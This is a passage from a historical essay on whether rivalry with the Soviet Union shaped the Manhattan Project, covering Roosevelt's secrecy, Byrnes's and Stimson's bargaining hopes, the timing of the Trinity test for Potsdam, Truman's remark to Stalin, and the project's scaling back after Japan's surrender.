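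Less than four weeks later, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr's proposal down. They wrote that the suggestion of informing the world about the bomb, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". The work was to remain a matter of "the utmost secrecy", and the two governments would go on collaborating after Japan's defeat. They also agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets to the Soviets. Roosevelt did not show the agreement to his advisers, and after his death they could not find an authenticated copy. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* records that Churchill had to send Stimson a photograph of it in the summer of 1945.

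Roosevelt may never have meant what he told his visitors. On 22 September, Bush (1944) noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Roosevelt had described Frankfurter's visit and had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. That does not fit Frankfurter's memory of a long and sympathetic conversation. Bernstein calls the president's behaviour "genial deception", and quotes Martin Sherwin's observation that if Roosevelt really was worried to death, he "took no action to remove the potential danger". Other historians think Roosevelt was sincere with Bohr and changed his mind at Hyde Park. Bernstein's reading seems better, because Roosevelt had also excluded the Soviets in 1942, at Quebec and in the ore agreement.

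Security does not fully explain the treatment of Bohr either. Bush and Groves discussed him on 23 September and both felt he was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret matters, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Bohr had offered Roosevelt a reason to bring the Soviets in as the danger from Germany faded, without asking anyone to stop building the bomb. Roosevelt chose to keep the Soviets out.

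### Three years or twenty

On 25 September, Bush told Conant in another memo, reprinted by Atomic Archive, that he was "much disturbed" by what he had heard at the White House. Roosevelt seemed to have settled postwar atomic policy with Churchill without asking his American advisers. Bush suspected that the president meant to share the bomb only with Britain and use it to control the peace of the world. He thought this might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts to build their own and eventually lead to a catastrophic conflict.

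Five days later, Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memo on international control, warning that the American lead would be short. They estimated that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt, but Bush and Conant repeated the estimate to the Interim Committee in May 1945. Groves told the committee that the Soviets would need about twenty years, because he thought that their science and industry were far behind and that they lacked uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

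Groves's estimate makes his best-known statement about Moscow harder to interpret. Kuznick quotes his statement that from about two weeks after he took charge, in September 1942, he never doubted that Russia was "our enemy", and that the project proceeded on that assumption. He was testifying in 1954 at Oppenheimer's security clearance hearing, when early suspicion of the Soviets could only reflect well on him. The statement probably still describes his real attitude, since it agrees with the remark Rotblat remembered from the dinner in March 1944 and with how Groves guarded secrets and pursued ore.

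If Groves really believed the Soviets were twenty years from a bomb, he was not racing them in 1945. An enemy that far behind was a reason for secrecy, and perhaps for a large stockpile later, but not for having a bomb ready by August. Bush and Conant thought the Soviets were much closer, but they wanted to negotiate before the race began. So neither estimate led its supporters to call for speed because of the Soviets.

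Showing that officials did not expect Soviet rivalry would require papers in which they treated the Soviet Union as a lasting partner or ignored it. Roosevelt's assurances to Bohr and Frankfurter come closest. In March 1945 he also told Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, that it was time to tell the Soviets how far the research had gone, but he did not act on this or on the assurances. Bush and Conant wanted to share information, but only because they expected an arms race if the United States refused.

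### Oranienburg and the hunt for uranium

On 15 March 1945 more than 600 American bombers attacked the Auer company's works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which processed uranium for the German project. The town lay in the part of Germany that the Soviets were due to occupy. Groves wrote in his memoirs that he recommended to Marshall that the air force destroy the plant because Alsos had no chance of reaching it before the Soviets. A separate raid that day on the German army headquarters at Zossen helped to disguise the reason for the attack.

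The day after the raid, Groves wrote his letter to Bissell saying that the Germans were behind in atomic work. Germany surrendered less than eight weeks later, too soon for anyone there to have turned uranium from Oranienburg into a bomb. The Soviets, who would soon hold the plant, had years to use it.

Groves had mixed reasons for seizing the Belgian ore near Stassfurt in April. The seizure settled his last doubts about a German bomb, but Stassfurt was also in the future Soviet zone, and the Americans removed the ore before the Soviets arrived. The Americans also raced the French to Haigerloch, which shows that Groves was prepared to keep German uranium and physicists from any ally except Britain.

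The Soviets were also searching Germany for atomic specialists and uranium. On 23 March, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, proposed sending special search teams. The Soviet Union's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 scientists, and nearly 40 of them went. The main team reached Berlin on 3 May, the day after the city fell, and persuaded or compelled German specialists to move to the Soviet Union. Despite the raid on Oranienburg and the removal of the Stassfurt ore, the Soviets found enough uranium in central Europe to save them, by their own estimate, at least a year.

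The bombing of Oranienburg is the clearest case of the project acting against the Soviet Union before Germany surrendered, but it does not show that the United States finished the bomb because of the Soviet Union. If the United States had decided to close Oak Ridge and Hanford, it would have had just as much reason to keep uranium from a possible rival, and perhaps more, since it would have had no bomb of its own.

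### Stimson's "master card"

Stimson's diary shows how officials linked the bomb to Moscow. On 31 December 1944 he told Roosevelt that the Soviets were spying on the project but had not yet learned anything important. He did not expect to keep the secret permanently, but he thought it essential not to confide in the Soviets without "a real quid pro quo". Roosevelt said he thought he agreed. Groves had noted after a meeting on 30 December that no one present was interested in "bringing Russia into the picture", at least for the time being.

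Bernstein suggests that Roosevelt and Stimson kept the project officially secret from the Soviets, who already knew about it, because formal disclosure would have led to questions and then to demands for a share, which the two men were not ready to answer. As long as the project was officially secret, the Soviets could not raise the subject without admitting to espionage. No direct evidence supports this explanation, but it is plausible. When Stimson last saw Roosevelt, on 15 March 1945, the president accepted that he would have to choose between continued secrecy with Britain and international control, but he died before making the choice.

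Stimson put the same problem to Truman in a memo on 25 April. He described the American monopoly as temporary and named Russia as probably the only other country that could start production within the next few years. He wrote that whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, had become "a primary question of our foreign relations". He also worried that a smaller nation might one day build a bomb in secret and use it on a much larger one. He was thinking about a danger to every country, of which the Soviet Union was the most immediate example.

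Stimson's diary for the following weeks deals more with bargaining. On 15 May he wrote that it would be terrible to gamble with such high stakes in diplomacy "without having your master card in your hand". He advised Truman to put off some negotiations with Stalin until after the test, which affected the planning for Potsdam. On 6 June the two men discussed what to ask of the Soviets in return for letting them into an atomic partnership. Truman said that he, like Stimson, had been thinking of a settlement in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Bernstein finds no sign that either man planned an explicit threat. They seem to have assumed that the Soviets would make concessions to end an American monopoly.

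During the same weeks, Stimson still valued Soviet help against Japan. On 21 May he told the State Department that if the United States had to invade, Soviet entry would almost certainly shorten the war and save American lives. He expected Stalin to join when he chose to, whatever the Americans did.

Stimson's plans depended on having the bomb, which gave him an interest in finishing it. But he did not use this as an argument for continuing. He assumed that the work would succeed and that the Army would use the bomb on Japan, and then asked what else the United States could do with it.

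### What Byrnes told Szilard

Byrnes seems to have connected the bomb with Moscow more directly. On 28 May 1945, shortly before he became secretary of state, he met Szilard and two other scientists from the project, Harold Urey and Walter Bartky. Szilard wanted to warn him that using the bomb could start an arms race. In an account published in 1949, Szilard said Byrnes thought that "possessing and demonstrating the bomb would make Russia more manageable in Europe", and did not argue that the United States needed to use it on Japanese cities to win the war.

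When Szilard retold the story in 1960, he said Byrnes had thought that "possession" of the bomb would make the Russians more manageable, and he no longer mentioned demonstrating it. Bernstein calls the change slight but significant. If Byrnes spoke only of possessing the bomb, the Soviet Union gave him a reason to finish it but not necessarily to use it, as demonstrating it would have required. Byrnes is reported to have denied Szilard's account altogether.

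Szilard gave his accounts four and fifteen years after losing the argument, so they are weak evidence of the exact words used. Byrnes's general attitude, as Szilard described it, is easier to confirm. Truman remembered Byrnes telling him in April that the bomb might let the United States "dictate our own terms at the end of the war". The Interim Committee's minutes are better evidence because they were taken at the time. On 31 May, three days after seeing Szilard, Byrnes objected to telling the Soviets about the bomb even in general terms, since Stalin would then ask to become a partner. He proposed that the United States "push ahead as fast as possible in production and research" to make certain it stayed ahead, while trying to improve political relations with Moscow. The committee broadly adopted his position.

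This is the closest any senior official comes in the wartime papers to saying that the country should keep building the bomb because of the Soviet Union. Byrnes had only recently come to this view. Less than three months earlier, he had suggested in his budget memo to Roosevelt that the project might continue on a smaller scale, which he would hardly have proposed if he already saw it as the main answer to Soviet power.

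### Would the work have stopped without a Soviet rival?

No document found in the main records of the two presidential briefings gives Soviet rivalry as the reason for continuing the Manhattan Project after the German threat faded. If it had been the reason, some trace of it should appear in the decisions of the winter and spring of 1944–45. In December 1944, Roosevelt, Stimson and Groves discussed keeping the Soviets out of the project, but nobody is known to have cited them as the reason for pursuing it.

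The project's instructions suggest instead that the reason to finish was the war. In October 1942 Stimson told Groves that his task was to help end the war by having a bomb as soon as he could, and that even one day was worth saving. Groves also put winning the war first in his April 1945 memo. He added that the country would be safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. He didn't name a rival, but by then only the Soviet Union could have been a serious one.

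Roosevelt's decision of December 1942 also counts against the idea that fear of Moscow drove the pace. For some months, he risked delaying the bomb to keep secrets from the Soviets.

However, the Soviet Union clearly influenced what officials planned to do after the first bombs. Byrnes's call to push ahead shows this, as does Stimson's report to Truman on 6 June. Stimson proposed an international committee with full power to inspect every country's atomic work, but admitted that the Soviets might refuse. In that case, he thought, the United States could build up enough bomb material to avoid being caught helpless. A government that expected no rival after the war would have had much less use for such a reserve.

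Historians cannot test what would have happened in 1945 without the Soviet Union. The war with Japan was enough to keep the work going until August, so any Soviet motive was an additional one during those months and could be decisive only after Japan surrendered. It probably made stopping even less attractive to the few men who thought about the postwar world, especially Stimson and Byrnes.

### Did Truman use the bomb to impress Moscow?

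The argument about the bomb's use began in earnest with Gar Alperovitz's 1965 book, *Atomic Diplomacy*. As he sums it up in *The History of the Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, the book concluded that the bombing was unnecessary, that American decision makers understood this at the time, and that by the late summer of 1945 diplomatic considerations about the Soviet Union were the main influence on the decision. He describes the evidence for the last point as "very substantial though not absolutely definitive". His second book on the subject, published in 1995, drew on many more documents.

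Alperovitz's case is strongest on the alternatives Truman passed over. One was to tell the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, had urged this since April, and on 28 May Truman told him to discuss it with the military leaders. They met the next day and postponed the offer. Stimson wrote in his diary that the meeting was awkward because some of those present could not be told about "the real features which would govern the whole situation", meaning the bomb. Alperovitz takes this to mean that Stimson and the others blocked the offer to avoid a peace before the bomb was ready.

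Bernstein thinks Stimson objected only to the timing. Stimson planned to issue a warning once bombing had weakened Japan, possibly with atomic bombs. When he learned on 16 July that Japan was trying to open peace talks, he called for a warning at once. Byrnes later removed the promise about the emperor from the Allied declaration at Potsdam. Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state, had warned Byrnes that the promise might stiffen Japanese resistance and would cause political trouble at home if it failed. Bernstein concludes that the administration was probably wrong not to make the offer sooner, but he attributes the mistake to fear of looking weak.

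Another option was to wait for the Soviet Union to attack Japan, which Stalin had promised to do within two or three months of Germany's defeat. At the White House meeting of 18 June, Marshall said Soviet entry might be "the decisive action levering them into capitulation", either then or shortly after an American landing. Truman said he wanted all the help he could get from Stalin, but he showed much less interest after the Trinity test. By 28 July, Byrnes was eager to "get the Japanese affair over with before the Russians got in", because he was worried about Chinese ports that the Soviets wanted.

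That remark blurs the distinction between ending the war and countering the Soviets, on which the whole debate depends. Byrnes wanted to end the war quickly because of the Soviets, so for him both motives supported using the bomb at the same time. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, as Kuznick summarises him, also combines motives, arguing that Truman wanted both to take revenge on Japan and to limit Soviet gains in Asia. This differs from claiming that Truman destroyed a city to send Stalin a message. Someone who wanted peace before the Soviets arrived had no reason to prolong the war in order to drop a bomb first.

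Bernstein argues that Truman used the bomb mainly to end the war, and that its effect on the Soviets was a bonus. He thinks the Army would have used it in the same way even if Russia had not existed. But he also believes that Truman's advisers might have reconsidered if they had expected the bombing to damage relations with Moscow, as the Franck Report had warned it would. They instead preferred the view of Conant, Compton and Oppenheimer that the world would take control of the weapon seriously only after seeing it used. In Bernstein's account, what officials believed about the Soviets therefore removed one possible reason not to use the bomb.

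Sherwin, whose work on the wartime years Bernstein describes as close to his own, puts more of the responsibility on Roosevelt. He traces the policy of withholding the bomb from the Soviets back through the Hyde Park and Quebec agreements, so Truman inherited it. This weakens any account in which a new and more hostile president turned the bomb against an ally. It also means that planning to use the bomb in diplomacy began before the 1945 arguments about Japan's surrender.

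By 2013 many historians held views close to Bernstein's. Wellerstein (2013), in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, reports a talk by J. Samuel Walker, a former historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who saw a consensus forming that the main motive for using the bomb was to end the war and that power over Moscow was a "derivative" benefit. Kuznick, who was there, disagreed and defended a view much closer to Alperovitz's. Wellerstein liked Walker's version because it did not assume that Truman was an especially far-sighted schemer.

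In his 2025 book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman misunderstood what he was approving. On 24 July Stimson urged Truman to spare Kyoto because destroying it might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians, when the United States would want a friendly Japan if the Soviets attacked in Manchuria. Truman did not mention this in his journal the next day. He wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", and that soldiers and sailors were to be hit, not women and children. Most scholars doubt that he believed this, but Wellerstein thinks that he did and was mistaken. If Wellerstein is right, Truman can hardly have been choosing to destroy a city to frighten Stalin, although Byrnes or Stimson may still have thought about it.

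In a draft speech of December 1945, Truman wrote that the decision "had nothing to do with Russia". His denial is weak evidence because he was responsible for the decision, and Wellerstein notes that the speech misrepresents it in other ways. The denial is also too sweeping, since Truman had discussed with Stimson in June what concessions the bomb might win from the Soviets.

The best evidence would come from moments when ending the war and impressing Moscow called for different actions. On 18 June Truman still wanted Soviet help, although it would strengthen Stalin's position in Asia. On 10 August he stopped the atomic bombing while another bomb was nearly ready, and soon made a concession over the emperor, although destroying a third city would have shown the Soviets that the United States could continue such attacks. His choices in June and August both weaken Alperovitz's argument. The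 delay over the emperor weakens Bernstein's, because Truman had refused the concession before Hiroshima and made it only after Nagasaki. Fear of looking weak may explain the delay, but nobody has found a document from the time in which Truman explains it himself, so it remains consistent with both readings.

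## Was the Trinity test timed for Potsdam, and what was Stalin told?

The dates of the conference and the test influenced each other. In May 1945 Truman put off his meeting with Stalin and Churchill until mid-July, at least partly so that he would know by then whether the bomb worked. Technical delays then pushed the test back towards the conference, and Los Alamos hurried to test the bomb on 16 July, the day before the leaders first met at Potsdam, outside Berlin. On 24 July Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin, apparently without saying that it was atomic, but Stalin already knew more than that from his spies.

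### The two calendars

The conference dates up to 1 June come from the State Department's *List of papers*, a guide to its published records of the Potsdam conference.

| Date in 1945 | The test | The conference |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Groves expects an implosion test in early July | |
| 6–13 May | Los Alamos explodes 100 tons of TNT as a rehearsal (7 May) | Churchill proposes a meeting, then asks for June |
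| 28–30 May | The planned date is still 4 July | Truman suggests about 15 July, and Stalin agrees |
| 1 June | | Churchill asks for 1, 2 or 3 July at the latest |
| 14 June | Oppenheimer moves the test to between 13 and 23 July | |
| 30 June | Los Alamos settles on 16 July | |
| 16 July | The bomb explodes at 5:30 a.m. | The first cable reaches Truman that evening |
| 17 July | | The conference opens |
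| 21 July | | Groves's full report reaches Truman |

### Why Truman chose mid-July

Churchill wanted to meet quickly, while large American and British armies were still in Europe. On 13 May he warned Truman by telegram that time was on Stalin's side "if he digs in while we melt away" (Churchill, 1945, in *Leahy Papers*). Truman had told him it would be hard to leave Washington before the fiscal year ended on 30 June, and Churchill hoped this would not delay the meeting.

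That was a reasonable excuse for avoiding June, but it does not fully explain 15 July. Stalin had said he could come at any time after 27 June. Truman's voyage across the Atlantic took about eight days, so he could have left at the end of the financial year and arrived about a week earlier than he did. On 5 June he told Churchill that 15 July was the earliest "practicable" date, without saying why (Truman 1945, in *Leahy Papers*).

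Truman was more open with his own advisers. According to the diary entry that Burr summarises, he told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, on 21 May that he wanted to delay the talks until July, when the first atomic device would have been tested. The same day, he cabled Churchill only that he might soon know more about a date. Stimson's notes of a talk on 6 June record Truman saying he had postponed the meeting "on purpose to give us more time".

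Alperovitz cites the Davies diary as evidence of atomic diplomacy. Burr notes that other historians, from Robert Maddox to Gabriel Kolko, deny that Truman timed the conference so he could use the bomb to intimidate the Soviets. Truman could have wanted the test result without planning to threaten anyone. At Potsdam he would have to decide how much Soviet help to seek against Japan and how to word a public warning to the Japanese, and both decisions depended on whether the bomb worked. But Stimson had been thinking about bargaining with the Soviets when he called the bomb a "master card" in May, so bargaining was probably part of the reason too.

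### Why Los Alamos chose 16 July

When Truman suggested 15 July for the Potsdam conference, the laboratory still planned to test the bomb on 4 July, eleven days earlier. SAH Archipedia, an architectural encyclopedia, attributes the later delay to trouble casting the explosive lenses. Plutonium was probably less of a problem, since Hanford had separated more than one bomb's worth by the end of May.

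On 30 June the laboratory's division leaders each gave the earliest date their work could be ready. *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test* records that their committee then set 16 July as the earliest date for the shot. According to CNM, Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, had forecast in June that the weather would be best on 18–21 July and second best on 12–14 July. The organisers chose a day between these two periods because the Potsdam conference was about to begin and the president needed the result.

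Groves pressed for speed. He wrote in his memoirs, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb*, that he was "extremely anxious" to keep to the schedule, partly because he knew a successful test would affect the timing and wording of the Allied ultimatum to Japan from Potsdam. Oppenheimer told his 1954 hearing that the laboratory had been under "incredible pressure" to finish before the Potsdam meeting. Groves, writing long after the war, emphasised Japan rather than the Soviet Union, which made the hurry easier to defend. But his explanation also fits what Truman did with the news.

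The Potsdam conference probably moved the test by only a few days. July 16 was the earliest day everything could be ready, so the laboratory might have chosen it even if it had been hurrying for another reason. The conference cannot explain the original schedule, because Groves forecast an early July test about two weeks before Churchill proposed the meeting.

Some Los Alamos scientists privately doubted that implosion would work at all, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, so the laboratory would have needed the test even without the Potsdam conference. Most of the parts of the gun-type bomb left for the Pacific on 14 July, two days before the test, so the Army was already sending a weapon to use on Japan whether or not implosion worked. The conference helps explain why the test took place on 16 July rather than 18 July, but it is poor evidence that the United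 States built the bomb to use in negotiations with Stalin.

### The decision to fire in bad weather

By 5 p.m. on 15 July, the crew had assembled the device and hoisted it to the top of a 100-foot steel tower. Gosling writes that Groves, Bush and Conant arrived in pouring rain. The plan was to fire at 4 a.m. the next day.

Rain could bring radioactive dust down on people nearby, and damp could ruin the electrical connections that fired the bomb. Groves also did not want the wind to carry the radioactive cloud over any town too large to evacuate. He worried most about Amarillo, Texas, some 300 miles away.

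In *The Test*, his 18 July report to Stimson, Groves described how he decided to go ahead on the 16th. Forecasters were almost certain of four days of good weather from the morning of the 17th, and gave the 16th about an 80 per cent chance. Thunderstorms came during the night, and many of the scientists urged him to postpone. He refused because a delay "might well have had crippling results" for the complicated equipment. He spent most of the night with Oppenheimer, protecting him from what Groves called the "generally faulty advice" of his assistants. The two men kept going outside to look for stars. The rain stopped by four o'clock, and they fired the bomb at half past five.

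Groves's technical reason is plausible, since wet wiring could have caused a misfire and the crew could not easily leave a finished bomb on a tower in a storm. He did not mention Potsdam in this part of the report, but his reader was there and did not need to be told. Nobody can now separate the two reasons, but either way he took a risk to gain a day. Clouds kept his two observation aircraft from getting over the site, so the scientists lost some of the measurements they wanted. The radioactivity on the ground was "fairly high" in places, and he admitted that for a few hours he was "none too comfortable". He reported no injuries, but he was writing two days after the test, far too soon to know whether the dust would make anyone ill.

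Truman would have lost little if Groves had waited. The conference lasted until 2 August, and the full report on the test did not reach him until 21 July. A test on 18 July, when Hubbard expected the best weather, would still have left Truman more than a week to use a detailed report.

Groves estimated the force of the explosion at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, which he called conservative. Anders gives 19,000 tons. The engineers had built a 70-foot steel tower half a mile from the explosion, as strong as part of a large office building, and anchored it in concrete. The blast tore it from its foundations. Groves wrote that he no longer considered the Pentagon, which he had helped to build, a safe shelter from such a bomb. He also told Stimson that their "real goal" was still ahead and that the test that counted would come in the war with Japan.

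### The news at Potsdam

The first message reached Stimson at 7:30 on the evening of 16 July. George Harrison, his assistant in Washington, had disguised it as news of a medical operation. "Diagnosis not yet complete but results seem satisfactory and already exceed expectations," Harrison (1945) wrote in *Department of the Army Files*, adding that "Dr. Groves" was pleased. Stimson took it straight to Truman and Byrnes. In a similarly coded cable the next day, Harrison conveyed the scale of the explosion by writing that the light would have been visible from Washington to Stimson's estate on Long Island, 250 miles away.

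Truman learned from these cables that the bomb had worked, but not what it could do. Groves's report arrived by courier at 11:35 a.m. on 21 July, and that afternoon Stimson read all of it aloud to Truman and Byrnes. Stimson wrote in his diary that Truman was "tremendously pepped up" and that Truman said it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence".

Churchill noticed the difference at that day's session without knowing the cause. Stimson had given him the report shortly before five o'clock, but Churchill had to leave for the meeting before finishing it. After reading the rest the next morning, he told Stimson that Truman had been "a changed man" who "generally bossed the whole meeting" and told the Russians which demands they could not have. The State Department's *Editor’s Note* takes this conversation from Stimson's diary. Churchill may have exaggerated, since he was inferring a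 cause after the fact and was delighted with the bomb. But he had formed his impression of Truman before he finished the report.

This confidence gained the Americans little. Truman made no open threat, and the Soviets kept their hold on Poland and Romania, two of the countries he and Stimson had hoped to bargain over. Byrnes thought the bomb gave the United States a significant advantage in the talks, but Davies, who sat at the table with the leaders throughout, disagreed.

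Truman used the news more directly in dealing with Japan. According to American Heritage, Stalin had told him on 17 July that the Soviet Union would enter the war on 15 August, and Truman wrote in his journal, "Fini Japs when that comes about." Six days later, at Truman's request, Stimson asked Marshall whether the Americans still needed the Russians. Marshall was not sure, though Stimson privately thought the bomb would be enough.

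On 23 July Harrison cabled that there was some chance of an attack on 1–3 August and a good chance on the 4th or 5th, and that it was almost certain before the 10th. When Stimson showed Truman the dates the next day, Truman said that they were just what he wanted and that they gave him his cue for the warning to Japan. The Allies issued the warning on 26 July, threatening "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic bomb.

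Wellerstein doubts that Truman fully understood the schedule. Another cable, which arrived early on 24 July, listed only bombs of the "tested type", with the first ready about 6 August and the second 24 August. It left out the untested gun-type bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first. A reader who did not know the difference between the two types might have expected one bomb in early August and then a gap of more than two weeks.

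Truman's journal suggests that he had listened closely to Groves's description. On 25 July Truman (1945) repeated its details about the steel tower half a mile away and the crater 1,200 feet wide. He called the weapon "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world" and wondered whether it was the destruction by fire prophesied in the Bible. He also thought it was good that neither Hitler's people nor Stalin's had discovered it.

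### Whether to tell Stalin

On 31 May the Interim Committee broadly sided with Byrnes against telling the Soviets about the bomb. But on 21 June it recommended that Truman inform Stalin at the Potsdam conference, because it thought postwar cooperation on atomic energy would require Soviet confidence. Many of the project's scientists had asked for the same thing.

Stimson explained his thinking at a 4 July meeting of the committee that managed atomic cooperation with Britain and Canada. Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson first gave Britain's consent to using the bomb on Japan, as the Quebec Agreement required, and said that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with Truman. Stimson then said he was concerned that if Truman told Stalin nothing about the bomb and the United States used it a few weeks later, the Allies might find it harder to be frank with one another (Bundy and Makins,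 1945, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*).

He had advised Truman to see first whether the Soviets were being frank about other questions. If they were, Truman might say that the United States was working on atomic fission for war, had made good progress and would soon try to use a weapon. If it succeeded, the Allies would need to discuss how to handle the discovery in the interests of peace. If Stalin asked for more, Truman should decline to say more for the time being.

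Churchill opposed any disclosure when Stimson told him about the test on 17 July, and Stimson argued with him at some length. At lunch the next day, Churchill found Truman determined to tell Stalin, preferably at the end of the conference. According to Churchill's note of the conversation, printed in the State Department's *Editor’s Note* on the lunch, he did not resist but suggested linking the news to the test, so that if Stalin asked why they had not told him before, they could say they had only just learned that the weapon worked. Truman was resolved "at all costs" not to give details. In *Truman's Diary Entry, 18 Jul 1945*, Truman (1945) wrote simply that he had decided to tell Stalin.

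Stimson wavered too. On 19 July he and his aide Harvey Bundy discussed whether to tell Stalin about the bomb with Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, and all three had doubts. On 22 July, after Churchill had read Groves's report, the three men and Churchill agreed that Truman should at least say that the work was under way and that the United States meant to use the weapon if it succeeded. Churchill supported disclosure because he was now inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations, whereas Stimson had first proposed disclosure to preserve trust.

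### The remark of 24 July

Truman spoke to Stalin on 24 July, as the afternoon session was breaking up. Nobody has found an official record of what he said. The State Department's *Editor's Note* on the exchange prints four accounts, all published after the war.

| Account | How he knew | What Truman told Stalin | How Stalin reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 1947 | Truman told him on the drive back | The US had a new bomb far more destructive than any other and would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered | Glad to hear of it, and hoped the US would use it |
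| Leahy, 1950 | Was at the session, and heard more from Truman later | The US had a powerful weapon, "more potent than anything yet seen in war" | No special interest, and did not seem to understand |
| Churchill, 1953 | Watched from about five yards away, then asked Truman | Gives no wording | "Seemed to be delighted", but "never asked a question" |
| Truman, 1955 | Spoke to Stalin himself | The US had "a new weapon of unusual destructive force" | No special interest, but hoped for "good use of it against the Japanese" |

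None of the four accounts includes the word "atomic". Only Byrnes reports that Truman called the weapon a bomb and said the United States planned to use it soon. His account is the earliest, but it is second-hand, and as secretary of state he had reason to show that the Americans had treated an ally properly. The disagreement about Stalin's mood is less important. Churchill was watching Stalin's face while Truman listened to his answer, and Stalin could have looked pleased without asking any questions.

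The accounts also differ about who translated. OSTI's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* says that Truman approached Stalin without an interpreter, but Churchill remembered interpreters being there. The State Department's heading for the conversation, reposted as TimeGhost's *Truman-Stalin conversation, 7:30 p.m*, lists Stalin's interpreter, Pavlov. Truman probably left his own interpreter behind and relied on Stalin's. That would have made the exchange look casual, as he said he intended, but it would also have meant that no American was there to write it down.

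Truman said much less than Stimson had suggested on 4 July. In his own version he did not mention atomic fission, and in none of the four versions did he propose discussing it after the war. He may have said so little partly on purpose. Stimson had advised a fuller statement only if the talks were going well, and by 24 July the two sides had quarrelled over much of Europe. The short remark let Truman say later that he had told Stalin before the attack, while giving Stalin nothing definite to ask about. The Interim Committee had wanted him to speak so that the Soviets would trust the United States enough to cooperate after the war, but a vague hint was unlikely to achieve that.

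### What Stalin already knew

Stalin had been receiving intelligence about the atomic project since the autumn of 1941, although Leahy thought he had not understood Truman. One of Stalin's best sources was Klaus Fuchs, Peierls's former colleague, who had joined the British team at Los Alamos. In early June 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier in Santa Fe a description of the implosion bomb and reported that the laboratory expected to test it in July. Stalin's government therefore knew about the design and the approximate test date more than six weeks before Truman spoke.

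Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was at Potsdam, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told his foreign minister, Molotov, about Truman's remark that evening. According to Zhukov, Stalin said they would have to get Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, to speed things up. Zhukov published this more than twenty years later, when Soviet readers would have liked to hear that Truman had not fooled Stalin. But his account fits what Stalin probably understood.

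Stalin already knew the bomb existed, so withholding the details protected little. The Americans might have gained some trust by being franker, as Bohr had argued in 1944. But Stalin would have known that they were telling him only after three years of secrecy, with the weapon almost ready to use, and he might well have taken a full account as a threat.

### From Hiroshima to the decree of 20 August

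The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, a week before the date Stalin had given Truman. According to Conrad's review of *Racing the Enemy*, Hasegawa argues that Stalin hurried the attack because the atomic bombs showed him that time was against him. But 8 August was also exactly three months after Germany's defeat, the deadline Stalin had promised his allies, so the bombs may have brought the attack forward by only a few days. If Hasegawa is right, the bombs hastened Soviet entry into a war that Byrnes had hoped to finish before the Russians got in.

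That same day Stalin talked with Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, about how difficult and dangerous it was to develop an atomic bomb, and disclosed that the Soviets were working on their own. Hasegawa calls the conversation "startling". Stalin was franker about his project than Truman had been about the American one two weeks earlier, although Hiroshima had since made the subject public.

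On 20 August Stalin signed a decree reorganising the Soviet atomic project. It created a Special Committee under Beria, with Kurchatov as a member, to direct all work on atomic energy from uranium. A new administration was to run the laboratories and build the plants, and Beria was also to organise more spying on foreign atomic work.

Stalin had known about the American project for almost four years, but his own was still small in May 1945. He may have doubted his spies' reports, or thought a country at war could not afford the plants needed to make a bomb. He made the bomb a top priority only after the war in Europe had ended and American bombs had destroyed two Japanese cities. The timing suggests that the attacks on Japan did more than the reports from Los Alamos or anything Truman said at Potsdam to persuade him that he needed a bomb quickly.

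## What happened to the project when Japan surrendered too?

Japan surrendered on 14 August 1945. The United States then had no enemy to bomb, and no other country had an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project shrank fast but did not close. By February 1946 everyone who had led a technical division at Los Alamos at the end of the war had left, and Groves had closed or idled large parts of the Oak Ridge plants. But Hanford was still making plutonium, and Los Alamos was still turning it into bomb cores. The war with Japan had been the strongest reason to continue after Germany's defeat, so what happened to the project after that war ended helps show how much the other reasons mattered.

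### The order of 10 August

Under the order of 25 July, the Army Air Forces were to drop further bombs on Japan as soon as the project's staff had them ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall in a memo that the next bomb was ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote at the bottom that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein trusts the diary and thinks Truman acted to spare civilians.

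The Army now needed Truman's approval to use another bomb, but Los Alamos could keep making them. On 13 August General John Hull, who worked on plans for the Pacific, and Colonel L. E. Seeman, an assistant to Groves, discussed the supply of bombs by telephone. *The Third Shot and Beyond* (2012), which reproduces the transcript, reports that the Army expected the third bomb by 23 August. Seeman told Hull that another would follow early in September.

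In *Endings*, the first chapter of *Five Days in August*, Michael Gordin argues that before Japan gave in, almost nobody expected two bombs to be enough. The assembly team on the Pacific island of Tinian stayed ready to put together a third bomb until Japan signed the surrender on 2 September, because the Allies feared that a military coup in Tokyo might restart the fighting.

### What closed and what kept running

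Stimson and Marshall approved a plan for the plants in late August, according to Gosling. Groves carried it out within weeks. The Department of Energy's *Postscript* describes his first policy as "hold the line", which meant keeping the plants and their staff in good order, finishing construction already under way and saving money until a civilian commission could take over.

| Site | Closed or cut back | Kept or expanded |
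|---|---|---|
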